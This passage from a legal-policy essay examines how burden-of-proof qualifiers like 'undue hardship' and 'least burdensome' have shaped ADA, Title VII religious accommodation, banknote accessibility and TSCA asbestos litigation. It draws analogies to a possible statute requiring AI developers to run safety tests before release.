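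The worry is fair, but the statutory factors refer to the employer's resources and not to the benefit to the worker. Posner's reading is possible because Congress did not make the list exhaustive. But it turns a test of what the employer can afford into a proportionality test, and it requires the worker to make the first showing.

The Second Circuit asked much less of the worker in *Borkowski v. Valley Central School District* (1995). Kathleen Borkowski, a school library teacher in New York State, had suffered a serious head injury and had trouble controlling classes. The school district denied her tenure, and she argued that it should have given her an assistant. The court also weighed costs and benefits, but Borkowski only had to suggest a plausible accommodation whose costs did not, on their face, clearly exceed its benefits. The district then had to persuade the court that the proposal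 was unreasonable or an undue hardship. The court revived her case, which the trial judge had dismissed.

In *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), the Supreme Court divided the burden of proof between worker and employer. Robert Barnett hurt his back handling cargo and moved to a job in the mailroom. When more senior employees became entitled to bid for that job, he asked the airline for an exception so he could keep it. The Court held that a worker need only show that an accommodation seems reasonable "on its face", meaning in the ordinary run of cases. The employer must then prove hardship in the particular case.

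| | What the worker must show | What the employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| *Vande Zande* | The accommodation would work and its cost is in proportion to its benefit | The cost is excessive compared with the benefit or the employer's finances |
| *Borkowski* | A plausible accommodation exists, and its cost does not clearly exceed its benefit | The accommodation is unreasonable or an undue hardship |
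| *Barnett* | The accommodation seems reasonable in the ordinary run of cases | Particular circumstances make it an undue hardship |

That part of *Barnett* helps workers. But the Court also held that an accommodation that violates an established seniority system is ordinarily unreasonable, unless the worker shows special circumstances, such as an employer that often makes exceptions. The airline therefore did not have to show that keeping one man in the mailroom would have caused it any hardship.

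These differences matter most when there is little evidence about cost. The employer has the budgets and supplier quotes, while the worker usually has neither. *Borkowski* puts the burden of proof on the employer because it has this information. A statute that made a regulator prove that an AI safety test was reasonable would instead put the burden on the party without the information.

### The stricter rule for public bodies

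State and local governments must meet a stricter test to use this defence. Under Justice Department regulations, a public body that refuses a change because of "undue financial and administrative burdens" has to prove the burden. The head of the body, or someone the head designates, must make the decision after considering all the resources available for the programme, and must put the reasons in writing. The body must still take any other step that would give disabled people the service without an undue burden.

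Suppose a town cannot afford a lift to its upstairs courtroom. The mayor may be able to justify refusing to install one, but the town would still have to move a hearing to the ground floor if someone in a wheelchair needed to attend.

The last requirement probably does the most to protect the duty. Under a rule modelled on this one, an AI developer that proved ten weeks of testing was too much would still have to do the four or five weeks it could manage, and a senior executive would have had to sign a statement explaining why it could not do more. The written statement also makes it harder to invent a reason after somebody sues.

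### The banknote case

The most instructive ruling on the burden defence is the D.C. Circuit's *American Council of the Blind v. Paulson* (2008). The Council and two visually impaired men sued the Treasury under section 504 in 2002 because blind people could not tell one US banknote from another. The court cited a 1995 study of 171 authorities that issue currency, in which only the United States printed every denomination in the same size and colour. A portable reading device was on sale, but it cost $270 and had trouble with $20 notes.

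The trial judge ruled against the Treasury in 2006, and the appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The Treasury's main defence was cost. Its Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which makes the notes, estimated the cost of three possible changes and reported what it had spent on two recent redesigns to deter counterfeiters.

| | One-off cost | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Larger numerals | about $4.5 million | up to $0.4 million |
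| A feature that people can feel | $45–75 million | $9–18 million |
| A different size for each denomination | possibly over $200 million | no estimate |
| 1996 redesign against counterfeiting | about $34 million | over $31 million |
| 2004 redesign against counterfeiting | over $113 million | over $25 million |

Even the highest estimate for a tactile feature was lower than the cost of the 2004 redesign. Judge Rogers, who wrote the majority opinion, saw no reason why the Treasury could afford one and not the other, since section 504 was as much a command from Congress as the law behind the spending to prevent counterfeiting. The Bureau had earned $525 million in 2004. It expected to redesign its notes every seven to ten years, and could save money by adding the tactile feature during a redesign.

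The estimates were probably too high as well. They included the $1 note, which accounts for about half of all notes printed, although the council was not asking to change it. In 1983 the Bureau had put the cost of a tactile feature at $8.1 million, plus about $3 million a year, and prices had only about doubled since then.

Rogers also framed the question in a way that made the defence harder to win. The council had asked for accessible money, not for one particular design, so the Treasury had to show that every workable option would be an undue burden, not just the most expensive one. Because other countries had already adopted accessible features, she considered the Treasury's burden of proof "particularly heavy". A developer might find it similarly hard to argue that a safety test is an undue burden if its competitors already run that test before each release.

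Judge Randolph's dissent focused on costs to other people. By one estimate, adapting or replacing the country's roughly 7 million food and drink vending machines would cost $3.5 billion if notes came in different sizes. The majority did not decide whether such costs count. It found the evidence too weak in any case, because the vending industry's survey covered only eight firms and seemed to assume that the $1 note would change. "Assertions are not evidence", Rogers wrote. The Treasury lost because it could not prove the burden. Lack of proof was also largely why Iowa had lost its truck case, in which the state could not show that its law had the claimed benefit.

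Randolph had a better point about whether the changes would work. Randolph thought the courts had identified only one effective design, a different size for each denomination, which was also the most expensive. The cheaper tactile features might not work well enough. In a Canadian study, blind testers failed to identify 33.8 percent of notes that had been in circulation for a year. The majority answered that the Treasury had conceded blind people could detect the features on foreign notes and had chosen to argue only about cost. That was reason enough to rule against the Treasury, but it did not solve the design problem.

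### Waiting for the new notes

The Treasury has still taken a very long time to comply. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of the Blind v. O'Neill*, the trial judge issued an injunction in October 2008 that required the Treasury to make each note except the $1 accessible before approving that note's next redesign. The injunction set no dates, so the Treasury could comply at the pace of its anti-counterfeiting work.

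The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Meaningful Access Program* describes a plan that the Treasury Secretary approved in 2011. The Bureau would add a raised feature to the notes, continue to introduce large, high-contrast numerals and different colours, and distribute electronic readers. Only the raised feature would let a blind person identify a note without a device. In May 2016 the American Council of the Blind (2016) protested that the first tactile note had been delayed by another six years, to as late as 2026. The Treasury blamed "significant developments in counterfeiting technology", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Council of the Blind v. O'Neill* (2019).

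The council asked for firm deadlines three times. Judge Beryl Howell, who had taken over the case, refused in 2012 and again in January 2017. The appeals court sent the second refusal back for lack of evidence and rejected the Treasury's argument that handing out readers was enough. But it held that the judge could consider what the deadlines would cost. In August 2019 Howell found that the Treasury was still not complying, but she refused a third time because it was working steadily towards compliance and the proposed dates were not feasible.

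Cost affected the case again after the undue burden defence had failed. In 2008 the Treasury could not show that accessible notes would be an undue burden, but a decade later it avoided a deadline partly because of the expense and disruption of meeting one. Judges have wide discretion over injunctions, and the rules about who must prove undue burden do not control how they use it.

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Defendant's Status Report* (2026), filed in March, said that a $10 note with a raised feature was on schedule for production in 2026. By then, the Bureau had distributed about 117,000 readers, and people had downloaded its phone apps about 204,000 times. The production date may have slipped by a year, since the Federal Reserve said in its print order for 2024 that a 2026 release would require production to start in 2025. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) approved its print order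 for 2027, including up to 198 million $10 notes, without mentioning the new design.

The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Redesign* gives later planned release dates for the other notes: 2028 for the $50, 2030 for the $20, 2032 for the $5 and 2034 for the $100. If the Bureau keeps to that schedule, it will finish 32 years after the council sued. Some of the delay reflects technical difficulty, as Randolph suggested it might in his dissent. But a deadline in the original order would at least have forced the Treasury to justify each postponement, instead of leaving the council to argue for a date.

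### Why workers lost anyway

Unlike the banknote plaintiffs, most workers who sued under the ADA in its early years did not win. Ruth Colker's *The Americans with Disabilities Act: A Windfall for Defendants* (1999) found that employers won more than 93 percent of the reported employment cases that trial courts decided on the merits, and 84 percent of those that were appealed. Only plaintiffs in prisoners' rights cases did as badly.

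These figures exaggerate how weak the law was, because they leave out settlements and requests that employers granted. Judges are also more likely to write an opinion when they end a worker's case than when they send it to a jury. But these biases probably don't fully explain a figure as high as 93 percent. Colker blamed judges for ending cases that juries should have heard and for disregarding the EEOC's guidance.

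Cost was seldom the reason. Porter and another law professor, Mark Weber, have both studied the hardship defence, and both report that employers rarely win by showing that an accommodation is too expensive. One explanation is that most accommodations are cheap. The Job Accommodation Network, a government-funded advice service, surveyed employers between 2019 and 2022. HR Daily Advisor reports the answers of the 720 who gave cost information:

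| Type of cost | Share of employers | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | – |
| One-off | 43.3% | $300 |
| Every year | 7.2% | $3,750 a year |

The Pacific ADA Center's *New report shows workplace accommodations are usually low in cost* (2025) says that most employers in the network's newer survey again reported little or no cost. Both surveys probably understate the cost of what workers ask for, because they cover only accommodations that employers made and leave out any that were refused as too expensive. They still suggest why hardship rarely comes up in court, since few employers would want to argue before a jury that $300 was a significant expense.

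Workers lost even though accommodations were cheap. Until 2008, a large part of the reason was that courts defined disability narrowly. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the airline rejected severely short-sighted twin sisters as pilots because of their eyesight without glasses. The Supreme Court held that they were not disabled, because they could see normally with glasses. People who controlled epilepsy or diabetes with medicine then faced the same problem. An employer could reject them because of their condition and then argue in court that it was too mild to count as a disability. When a worker lost on this point, the court did not consider accommodation, and the employer did not have to prove hardship.

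Congress rejected this approach in amendments that took effect in January 2009, which broadened the definition of disability and told judges to disregard the benefit of medicines and most devices. Stephen Befort's *An Empirical Examination of Case Outcomes Under the ADA Amendments Act* (2013) compared rulings under the old and new definitions. Judges were applying both during the same period because the amendments did not cover earlier events. The results suggest that the narrow definition had not been the only obstacle for workers. Under the new definition, employers won much less often by arguing that the worker was not disabled, but more often by arguing that the worker was not "qualified", meaning unable to do the essential parts of the job even with reasonable accommodation.

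Some of that shift may have occurred because a broader definition lets more people with weak claims sue, as well as more with strong ones. But we would also expect it if judges who were reluctant to impose the duty had started relying on the next available limit. Under either explanation, they did not turn to undue hardship, where the employer would have had to prove its costs.

A large AI developer would have similar reasons to avoid a hardship defence, since it would struggle to prove that a $15 million test was a significant expense. Its lawyers would do better to argue that the law did not cover the model or that the test was not "reasonable", particularly if the regulator had to prove reasonableness.

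The word "reasonable" still limits the duty to accommodate. Weber argues in *Unreasonable Accommodation and Due Hardship* (2010) that it should not be a separate test. On this reading, reasonable accommodation and undue hardship are a single question, and judges should compare the cost with the employer's resources, not with the benefit to the worker. This reading fits the factors Congress listed better than *Vande Zande* does. But the Supreme Court refused in *Barnett* to read "reasonable" as merely "effective", so an employer can still defeat a request it could easily afford.

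## Religious accommodation: the same words read two ways

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless doing so would cause "undue hardship on the conduct of the employer's business". Congress defined "undue hardship" in the ADA but not in Title VII, and for 46 years most judges excused employers from nearly any cost. Comparing the two laws is close to an experiment on how much a definition matters, although the laws also differed in other ways.

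### Saturdays at TWA

The EEOC introduced the phrase "undue hardship" in a 1967 guideline. According to the Supreme Court's *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the agency often ruled against employers in its early decisions. For example, it found no undue hardship in training a colleague to cover a two-week religious absence. Some courts doubted that Title VII required any accommodation, so in 1972 Congress wrote the agency's words into the act. The sponsor, Senator Jennings Randolph, observed the Sabbath on Saturday and wanted to protect workers who did the same. The Senate approved the amendment unanimously after a debate that fills less than two pages of the Congressional Record. Randolph did not explain how much hardship would be undue.

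The Supreme Court took up that question in *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Hardison* (1977). Larry Hardison was a clerk at the airline's Kansas City maintenance base, in a department that supplied aircraft parts around the clock. He adopted a faith that forbids work from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday. A night shift let him keep that Sabbath until he moved to a day job in another building, where he was second from the bottom of the seniority list. Senior staff had first choice of shifts, and few of them wanted Saturdays. Hardison refused to work on his Sabbath, and the airline fired him.

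An appeals court thought TWA could have let him work four days a week, paid someone else overtime or arranged a swap. The Supreme Court rejected all three options by seven votes to two. Most of Justice White's opinion concerned seniority. TWA did not have to break its union agreement by denying a senior colleague Saturdays off. But White also wrote, about the options that would only have cost money, that making TWA bear "more than a de minimis cost" would be an undue hardship. A de minimis cost is too small to be worth noticing.

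In dissent, Justice Marshall put the cost of overtime at $150 for three months, after which he thought Hardison could return to his old building. He wrote that it "defies both reason and common sense" to conclude that one of the country's largest airlines could do no more. The majority doubted that Hardison could go back, and if he couldn't, TWA would have had to keep paying overtime at a rate of $600 a year. The majority also worried that other employees might want their own Sabbaths off. Marshall answered that only one other such conflict had arisen at TWA since 1945.

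In a footnote, White described the costs that TWA did not have to bear as "substantial". Many costs are more than trifling but not substantial, so this threshold is very different from the one in the main text, which lower courts mostly followed.

### What employers could refuse

*Failure to Accommodate*, a law-review article written while *Groff* was pending, and the *Groff* opinion itself collect examples of what the de minimis reading allowed:

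| Worker | Request | Why the employer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sikh applicant for a restaurant manager's job, 1981 | Keep his beard | Customers might dislike it |
| Officer who kept the Sabbath, 2008 | Time off for the Sabbath | No extra cost, but colleagues would have "hard feelings" |
| Orthodox Jewish police officer in New York, 2013 | Keep his beard | Officers might need respirators, though only about 69 percent had them |
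| Muslim woman at an aviation company, 2017 | Wear a hijab | Negative stereotypes of Muslims might harm the business |
| Seventh-day Adventist applying to be an assistant manager at Walmart, 2021 | Keep Saturdays free, for example by trading shifts | Holidays, illness and vacancies could leave too few managers |

Walmart was making more than $11 billion a year, but under this reading its size hardly mattered, because a cost can be more than trifling whatever the employer earns. In some of these cases, the employer did not have to show any financial cost.

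*Failure to Accommodate*, whose writers had also filed a brief supporting Groff, examined 140 cases from 2000 to 2023 in which judges ruled on undue hardship without a trial. Working-class employees, such as cashiers and bus drivers, brought 117 of them. These workers tend to have fixed shifts and uniforms, and employers can replace them cheaply. The article also cites a count by another worker's lawyers, in which members of minority faiths won 14.3 percent of their appeals and other employees won 30.7 percent. Members of minority faiths brought nearly half the appeals, so employees as a whole must have won a little under a quarter.

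These figures come from advocates, and they don't show that religious workers did worse than disabled workers, who also lost most of their reported appeals. But religious workers often lost because of the hardship defence, while disabled workers seldom did.

### Why Congress defined the phrase for disability

The drafters of the ADA had seen how a court could interpret "undue hardship" when a statute left it undefined. The Senate committee that handled the bill stated in its 1989 report that the principles of *Hardison* would not apply. The ADA also defines undue hardship as "significant difficulty or expense", which excludes costs like the $150 in *Hardison*, a small sum for an airline.

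But the definition cannot explain the whole difference between the two laws, because some judges were already reading "undue hardship" more generously for disabled workers before Congress defined it. Schuchman, writing in the *Indiana Law Journal*, contrasts *Hardison* with *Nelson v. Thornburgh*, a case decided in 1983, seven years before the ADA, in which a trial judge found no undue hardship in accommodating three blind employees at far greater cost.

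One likely reason is that religion raises a constitutional problem that disability does not. The First Amendment's Establishment Clause limits how far government may favour religion, and TWA had argued that the duty to accommodate religion violated it. The justices did not decide that question in *Hardison*, but several scholars and a few judges suspected the constitutional concern explained the result. White also objected that TWA would be choosing who got Saturdays off according to their beliefs. A wheelchair ramp does not take anything from colleagues in this way.

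A stricter definition doesn't guarantee that workers win, either. Shu (2026) studied all 151 federal cases about disabled workers who asked to work remotely, and reports that courts historically sided overwhelmingly with employers. Judges often assumed that hardly any job could be done at home. A judge can apply a strict definition of hardship and still accept weak evidence of it.

### The mail carrier

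Between 1996 and 2021, members of Congress introduced at least 16 bills to correct *Hardison*. None passed, and the courts made the change instead.

Gerald Groff, an Evangelical Christian who would not work on Sundays, delivered mail in rural Pennsylvania. After the Postal Service agreed to deliver Amazon parcels on Sundays, he transferred to a seven-employee station that had no Sunday deliveries. That station began delivering Amazon parcels on Sundays in 2017. Colleagues covered his Sundays, and at peak season the postmaster also made deliveries. The Postal Service disciplined Groff repeatedly until he resigned in January 2019. The appeals court ruled against him, finding that his exemption had burdened his colleagues, disrupted work and lowered morale. The judges noted that the de minimis standard was "not a difficult threshold to pass".

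By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, even the government's lawyers agreed that the de minimis reading was wrong. Justice Alito wrote for a unanimous Court that a hardship is at least something hard to bear, and that an "undue" one is excessive or unjustifiable. An employer must now show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Judges must consider the practical effect of the particular request, given the employer's nature, size and operating costs. An expense that would excuse a small shop might not excuse the Postal Service, which has more than 600,000 employees.

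The Supreme Court also held that an employer can't count as hardship co-workers' or customers' dislike of a religion, or their resentment that someone has received an accommodation. Other effects on colleagues count only if they affect the business. An employer that rejects one solution, such as forcing others to work overtime, must still consider alternatives such as voluntary shift swaps. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, added that serious hardship for the staff can be hardship for the business, because managing employees is part of running it.

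The justices reinterpreted *Hardison* rather than overruling it, relying on the word "substantial" in White's footnote, and kept its protection of seniority rights. Groff had asked them to adopt the ADA's wording and tell judges to draw on decades of disability cases. They declined, so although the two standards are now close, each has its own precedents.

The justices sent Groff's case back. In January 2025, the trial judge refused to rule for either side without a trial, according to the law firm Constangy's *A sneak peek at what a religious accommodation trial might look like*.

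### Whether employees now win more often

Employers have found it harder to end these cases early. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Develop Hardship Test for Worker Religious Accommodations* counted at least four appeals courts that had revived workers' claims by December 2024. Constangy's *Three religious accommodation trends*, written for employers, describes three such reversals and says that many would have been hard to find in any two-year period before *Groff*. In a later case, a school had let a teacher call all students by their last names instead of using some students' new first names and pronouns, then withdrew permission after complaints. Akerman's *Religious Accommodations in the Post-Groff Era* explains that the appeals court overturned the school's early win because the facts on hardship were in dispute. These rulings give workers a chance at trial or a better settlement, but they don't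 decide the cases in the workers' favor.

Health workers who refused Covid-19 vaccines have done much worse. Bloomberg Law's *Frontline Health Workers Lose Ground in Religious Vaccine Cases* (2025) identified at least ten appeals-court opinions that cited *Groff* but still found undue hardship, because an exemption risked breaking state vaccine rules and exposing vulnerable patients to infection. In one, the Fourth Circuit held that exempting a hospital worker would have endangered patients. Workers who did not treat patients had better prospects. A jury awarded nearly $12.7 million to an IT specialist fired by a Michigan health insurer, though the two sides settled after the insurer asked for a new trial.

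The Ninth Circuit went furthest in *Williams v. Legacy Health*, decided in May 2026. Legacy, a hospital system, had refused religious exemptions from its vaccine mandate to staff who worked close to patients or colleagues. According to Religion Clause's *Requested Religious Exemptions from Vaccine Mandate Would Have Imposed Undue Hardship* (2026), the judges relied on Legacy's forecast, made when it refused the exemptions, that its ability to provide care would be acutely strained. The National Law Review's *Title VII Accommodation May Cause Non‑Monetary “Undue Hardship” To Employer* (2026) notes that the hardship did not have to be financial. The Employer Handbook's *Denied Every Religious Exemption Request, Attempted No Accommodations, and Still Won* adds that Legacy did not have to try alternatives one by one if all of them would have caused undue hardship. It did not matter that later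 evidence showed a lower risk or that other hospitals had granted exemptions.

That last point is hard to reconcile with the banknote case, where other countries' accessible money made the Treasury's defence harder to prove. If a court followed *Williams*, an AI developer could argue that its competitors' safety tests were irrelevant to its own burden. But the judges in the vaccine cases were deferring to a hospital's judgement about safety, whereas a developer that refused to test a model would be asking a court to excuse it from a safety measure.

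It is hard to tell how much of this record is due to *Groff*. Before 2023 the typical claim concerned a Sabbath, a beard or a headscarf. Many later claims concern vaccines, and hospitals would probably have won those under almost any standard, so their victories are weak evidence of whether someone like Hardison would now get Saturdays off. Phelps Dunbar's *As New Religious Accommodation Test Hits the Courts, Employers Face Higher Bar* (2026) reports that in 2025 claims reached their highest level in nearly a decade. If some of the added claims are weaker, the success rate could fall even though the law now favours workers more.

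Some of the workers' victories have little to do with hardship. *Religious Accommodations Under Title VII* (Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, 2026) lists several appeals that workers won because a trial judge had too quickly decided that their objection to a vaccine was not religious. In February 2026 a divided Third Circuit revived the claims of more than 100 hospital workers whose employer had offered testing instead of vaccination. The workers objected to swabs sterilised with a carcinogen, so the issue was whether the offer was reasonable (Mealey's, *Split 3rd Circuit Revives Hospital System Workers’ Title VII COVID Shot Claims*, 2026). Counting such cases as results of the new hardship standard would exaggerate its effect.

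A fairer test would compare similar requests before and after 2023, such as Sabbath claims against large employers. The revived cases suggest that workers with such claims would do better after 2023, at least in getting to trial.

### Leaving the threshold to judges

Title VII already put the burden of proof on the employer, as the ADA later did. This helped religious workers very little while the threshold was low, because almost any employer could prove that a request would cost more than a trifle. Legislators who want a qualifier to excuse only serious burdens therefore have to specify how serious a burden must be and who must prove it.

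Suppose a state required developers to test new models "unless unduly burdensome" without defining the phrase. A $15 million test costs far more than a trifle, so the *Hardison* reading would excuse every developer. Under the *Groff* reading, a company with billions in revenue would probably have to run the test. The first appeals court to interpret the law could choose either reading, perhaps in a case mainly about another issue, as *Hardison* was mainly about seniority. Defining the burden in the law as substantial in relation to the developer's resources would rule out the *Hardison* reading.

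## Toxic chemicals: the "least burdensome" requirement and the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas an employer that refuses to accommodate a worker has to prove the hardship itself. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could ban a chemical already on the market, it had to show that no lighter restriction would protect people adequately. EPA worked for ten years on a ban on asbestos, lost nearly all of it in court in 1991, and did not attempt another such ban until after Congress rewrote the act in 2016. Few qualifiers have come closer to defeating a legal duty than this "least burdensome" requirement, although EPA's own choices contributed a good deal to the result.

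### Two tests in one section

The act treated new and existing chemicals differently, as Rothschild explains in *Unreasonable Risk* (2023). EPA reviewed new chemicals before companies could sell them. The tens of thousands already in use in 1976, including asbestos, could stay on the market with no testing required. To restrict one of these under section 6, EPA needed a reasonable basis to conclude that it posed an "unreasonable risk". It then had to act "using the least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. The section listed the possible requirements, starting with a complete ban and moving to milder ones such as warning labels and record-keeping.

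Under this wording, EPA had to meet two burden tests. "Unreasonable risk" was a proportionality test, because EPA had to weigh the danger against the cost of reducing it. Under the "least burdensome" requirement, EPA also had to compare possible measures with one another. A ban that saved many lives at a modest cost could still be unlawful if warning labels would have reduced the danger enough.

Companies could challenge a rule in a federal appeals court, which had to set it aside if "substantial evidence" did not support it. Courts usually define this term fairly forgivingly, as evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, even if other evidence points the other way. But Congress had deliberately chosen this standard over the looser one that applies to most agency rules. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana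 and Mississippi, took that choice as an instruction to look closely.

### The 1989 ban

EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the danger was well known. It announced its interest in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. The record grew to 45,000 pages, according to a senator whom Rothschild quotes. In July 1989 EPA issued a rule that would end almost all uses of asbestos in three stages between 1990 and 1996.

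Much of the delay had little to do with science. Rothschild searched EPA's archives and found that the White House Office of Management and Budget had held up the ban after lobbying by the asbestos industry. The budget office wanted EPA to leave asbestos to the agency that regulates workplace safety. The act also required trial-like hearings in which companies could cross-examine witnesses.

EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 after an adjustment for time, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That works out at roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, which was not out of line with the values that EPA's own guidelines put on a life in the 1980s. But the average concealed enormous differences between products, and the court examined them one by one:

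| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Cement pipe | about 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

Banning brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, at a cost the Fifth Circuit described as comparatively low. The court was much more critical of the other bans. Judge Smith's opinion noted that banning pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost about a quarter of a billion dollars. It added that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more than twice as many Americans over the same 13 years as those bans would save.

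### Lives saved later

Most of the ban's costs would come within a few years, but many of its benefits would take decades to appear, because asbestos diseases develop 10 to 40 years after exposure. Economists usually discount future costs, counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent today. The court held that if EPA discounted costs, it should also discount lives saved, so that both were measured on the same basis.

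The judges accepted EPA's discount rate of 3 percent a year but objected that EPA had discounted each life from the date of exposure to asbestos instead of the date when the illness appeared. The choice of date makes a large difference because, at 3 percent, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as about 0.4 of a death prevented today.

EPA also counted only the lives the ban would save up to 2000. It called any lives saved later "unquantified benefits" and relied on them to justify the most expensive parts of the ban. The court said such benefits could tip the balance in a close case but were not a "trump card". It thought the category was for benefits an agency could not measure despite its best attempt, and that EPA had made no such attempt. A 20-year-old starting work in 1991 would have been at risk for more than 30 years after EPA's calculation ended. The calculation therefore left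 out much of the ban's intended benefit, and EPA lost partly because the benefit seemed so small.

An AI regulator would have more trouble with this part of the ruling than EPA did. The link between asbestos dose and disease was unusually well measured, so EPA could have produced better numbers. Nobody has comparable data for estimating how many catastrophes ten weeks of model testing would prevent. A court that applied the same reasoning would count the full cost of the tests but consider most of their benefit only as a tiebreaker in a close case.

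### What EPA had to analyse before choosing a ban

The court objected mainly that EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further rules under the act and one in which nobody manufactured asbestos products. EPA had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. EPA saw no reason to calculate the effects of milder measures because it believed that no exposure was free of risk, but the court answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

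Under the ruling, EPA had to do the following before it banned a product:

1. Start with the least burdensome option in the act and work upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each.
2. Show that the milder options would leave too much risk.
3. Compare the ban with a workplace that used the best controls already available, and assume that the government would make a reasonable effort to enforce its rules.
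4. Consider the dangers of substitutes if anyone produced credible evidence of them, and make a stronger case for a ban where no substitute existed.
5. Measure benefits over a sensible period, leaving unquantified only what it could not measure.
6. Show that the cost was reasonable in relation to the lives saved.
7. Disclose its methods while the public could still comment on them.

Some of these requirements had nothing to do with the words "least burdensome". For example, EPA had adopted a new way of estimating exposure after its hearings closed, which raised its estimate of the lives saved by banning asbestos gaskets from about 7 to 32. Most agencies would risk losing a case for doing that. The requirement about substitutes came from another part of the act, which required EPA to consider whether they were available. Substitutes mattered a good deal for asbestos pipe, because the most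 likely replacement was PVC, and EPA had estimated in a separate proceeding that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year.

The first two requirements did come from the qualifier, and they were the hardest to meet. Under the opinion, a ban "cannot stand if there is any other regulation" that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Nakayama (1992), a case note that Rothschild quotes, points out that a company could always propose a rule slightly narrower than EPA's and argue that it would work nearly as well. Similarly, a developer ordered to test a model for ten weeks could propose nine, and the regulator would have to prove that the tenth was necessary.

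The work also grew with the number of products. EPA officials later said the ruling required a cost–benefit analysis for each use of a chemical, and that a single chemical could have a hundred or more uses.

The court sided with EPA on some points. It agreed that EPA could use the act to deal with a danger found in many industries, and it did not overturn EPA's scientific judgements about the different types of asbestos. It also let EPA ban new uses of asbestos and products that had already left the US market by July 1989. But most of the asbestos products that Americans were still making and buying remained legal.

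### Twenty-five years without another ban

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked how little EPA used the act. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) counted only nine chemicals, new and existing, that EPA had controlled since 1976, and attributed the low number to high legal standards. In 2009 GAO counted five existing chemicals that EPA had regulated as unreasonable risks. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) gave the same figure, out of tens of thousands of chemicals.

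Nine chemicals in 18 years is a slow pace, but most of those years came before the 1991 ruling, so these counts do not show that the ruling caused the inactivity. EPA officials did tell GAO that, because of the ruling, the agency would most likely not attempt comprehensive bans or restrictions under section 6. According to Rothschild, EPA never again tried to ban an existing chemical under the old act.

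The act required EPA to regulate once it found an unreasonable risk, but gave it no general timetable for looking for one. If EPA expected to lose in court, it could avoid having to regulate by not making the finding.

### Whether EPA could have tried again

Rothschild argues that EPA lost largely because its analysis was poor, not because the act made regulation impossible, as the usual account holds. The agency left out the general population and several diseases, assumed that protective equipment would keep many workers safe, and refused to put a monetary value on a life.

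To show what a better analysis would have found, Rothschild recalculates an early version of the ban. In 1984 EPA expected it to prevent 2,279 deaths. Adding some of the people and diseases that EPA left out raises the total to about 4,400. If each life is worth $3.7 million, the average of the range in EPA's guidelines, the benefits are nearly $7.5 billion and the costs $5.8 billion. With the 10 percent discount rate that the White House preferred, the benefits fall to $1.4 billion and the costs to $1.9 billion, so the ban would have narrowly failed a cost-benefit test.

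The case for the ban was weaker by 1989, because industry had already stopped using asbestos in several major products. Rothschild values the 202 lives the final rule was expected to save at about $330 million, less than the rule's $450 million cost, though counting more of the people exposed would probably have made up the difference.

The recalculation shows that EPA could have defended the ban as a whole much better, but it gives less support for banning the products at the top of the table. Banning shingles would have cost at least $72 million per life saved, more than ten times Rothschild's figure, and a higher count of victims would have lowered that cost only if the additional victims had been harmed by shingles in particular. Better totals also would not have satisfied the least burdensome requirement, because EPA had not analysed any milder measures.

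EPA could have analysed a few alternatives, however. Rothschild thinks three or four would have satisfied the court, despite the opinion's more extreme language. Donald Elliott, EPA's general counsel at the time, considered that language "impossible and impractical" if taken literally. But he believed the judges really wanted some evidence that EPA had considered less drastic measures and had a rational basis for rejecting them, and he suggested reissuing the ban.

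The opinion supports Elliott, at least on brakes. The judges wrote that if EPA had properly considered the alternatives, they might have upheld the ban on asbestos brakes for new vehicles, most of which already had asbestos-free disc brakes. A ban on asbestos replacement brakes for older cars was harder to justify, because an engineering study that EPA had commissioned left the safety of asbestos-free replacements in doubt. Still, a narrower second rule would have had a reasonable chance of being upheld.

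EPA never wrote a new rule. The staff were demoralised, and the political appointees above them showed little interest. Asbestos use had also been falling since 1973, and one senior official recalled that "people were getting out of asbestos faster than EPA could write a rule". EPA settled for asking manufacturers to stop voluntarily.

The falling use of asbestos was a fair reason to drop the asbestos ban, but it does not explain why EPA banned nothing else. Demoralisation among its officials probably does. Mark Greenwood, who ran the toxics office after the ruling, doubted he could have found anyone to work on another section 6 rule. The asbestos rule had taken ten years and, by one former director's account, $5 million. The ruling may have left EPA with a power it could still use, but few officials wanted to spend another decade testing it.

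### The 2016 reform

States filled part of the gap. By the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on toxic chemicals, and manufacturers often changed their products nationwide to satisfy the strictest state. The chemical industry began to ask Congress for uniform federal rules. Democrats wanted a stronger act and could now offer those rules in exchange, and Congress amended the act in 2016 with support from both parties.

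The amendments removed the words "least burdensome" from section 6. EPA must now first decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, without considering "costs or other nonrisk factors". For cancer, it generally looks for an added risk of between one in a million and one in 10,000, depending on who is exposed. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must regulate until that risk is gone, and it considers costs only when choosing how to regulate. Under the amended law, the asbestos pipe ban's cost of $43 million or more per life saved could have affected which measure EPA chose, but could not have excused it from acting.

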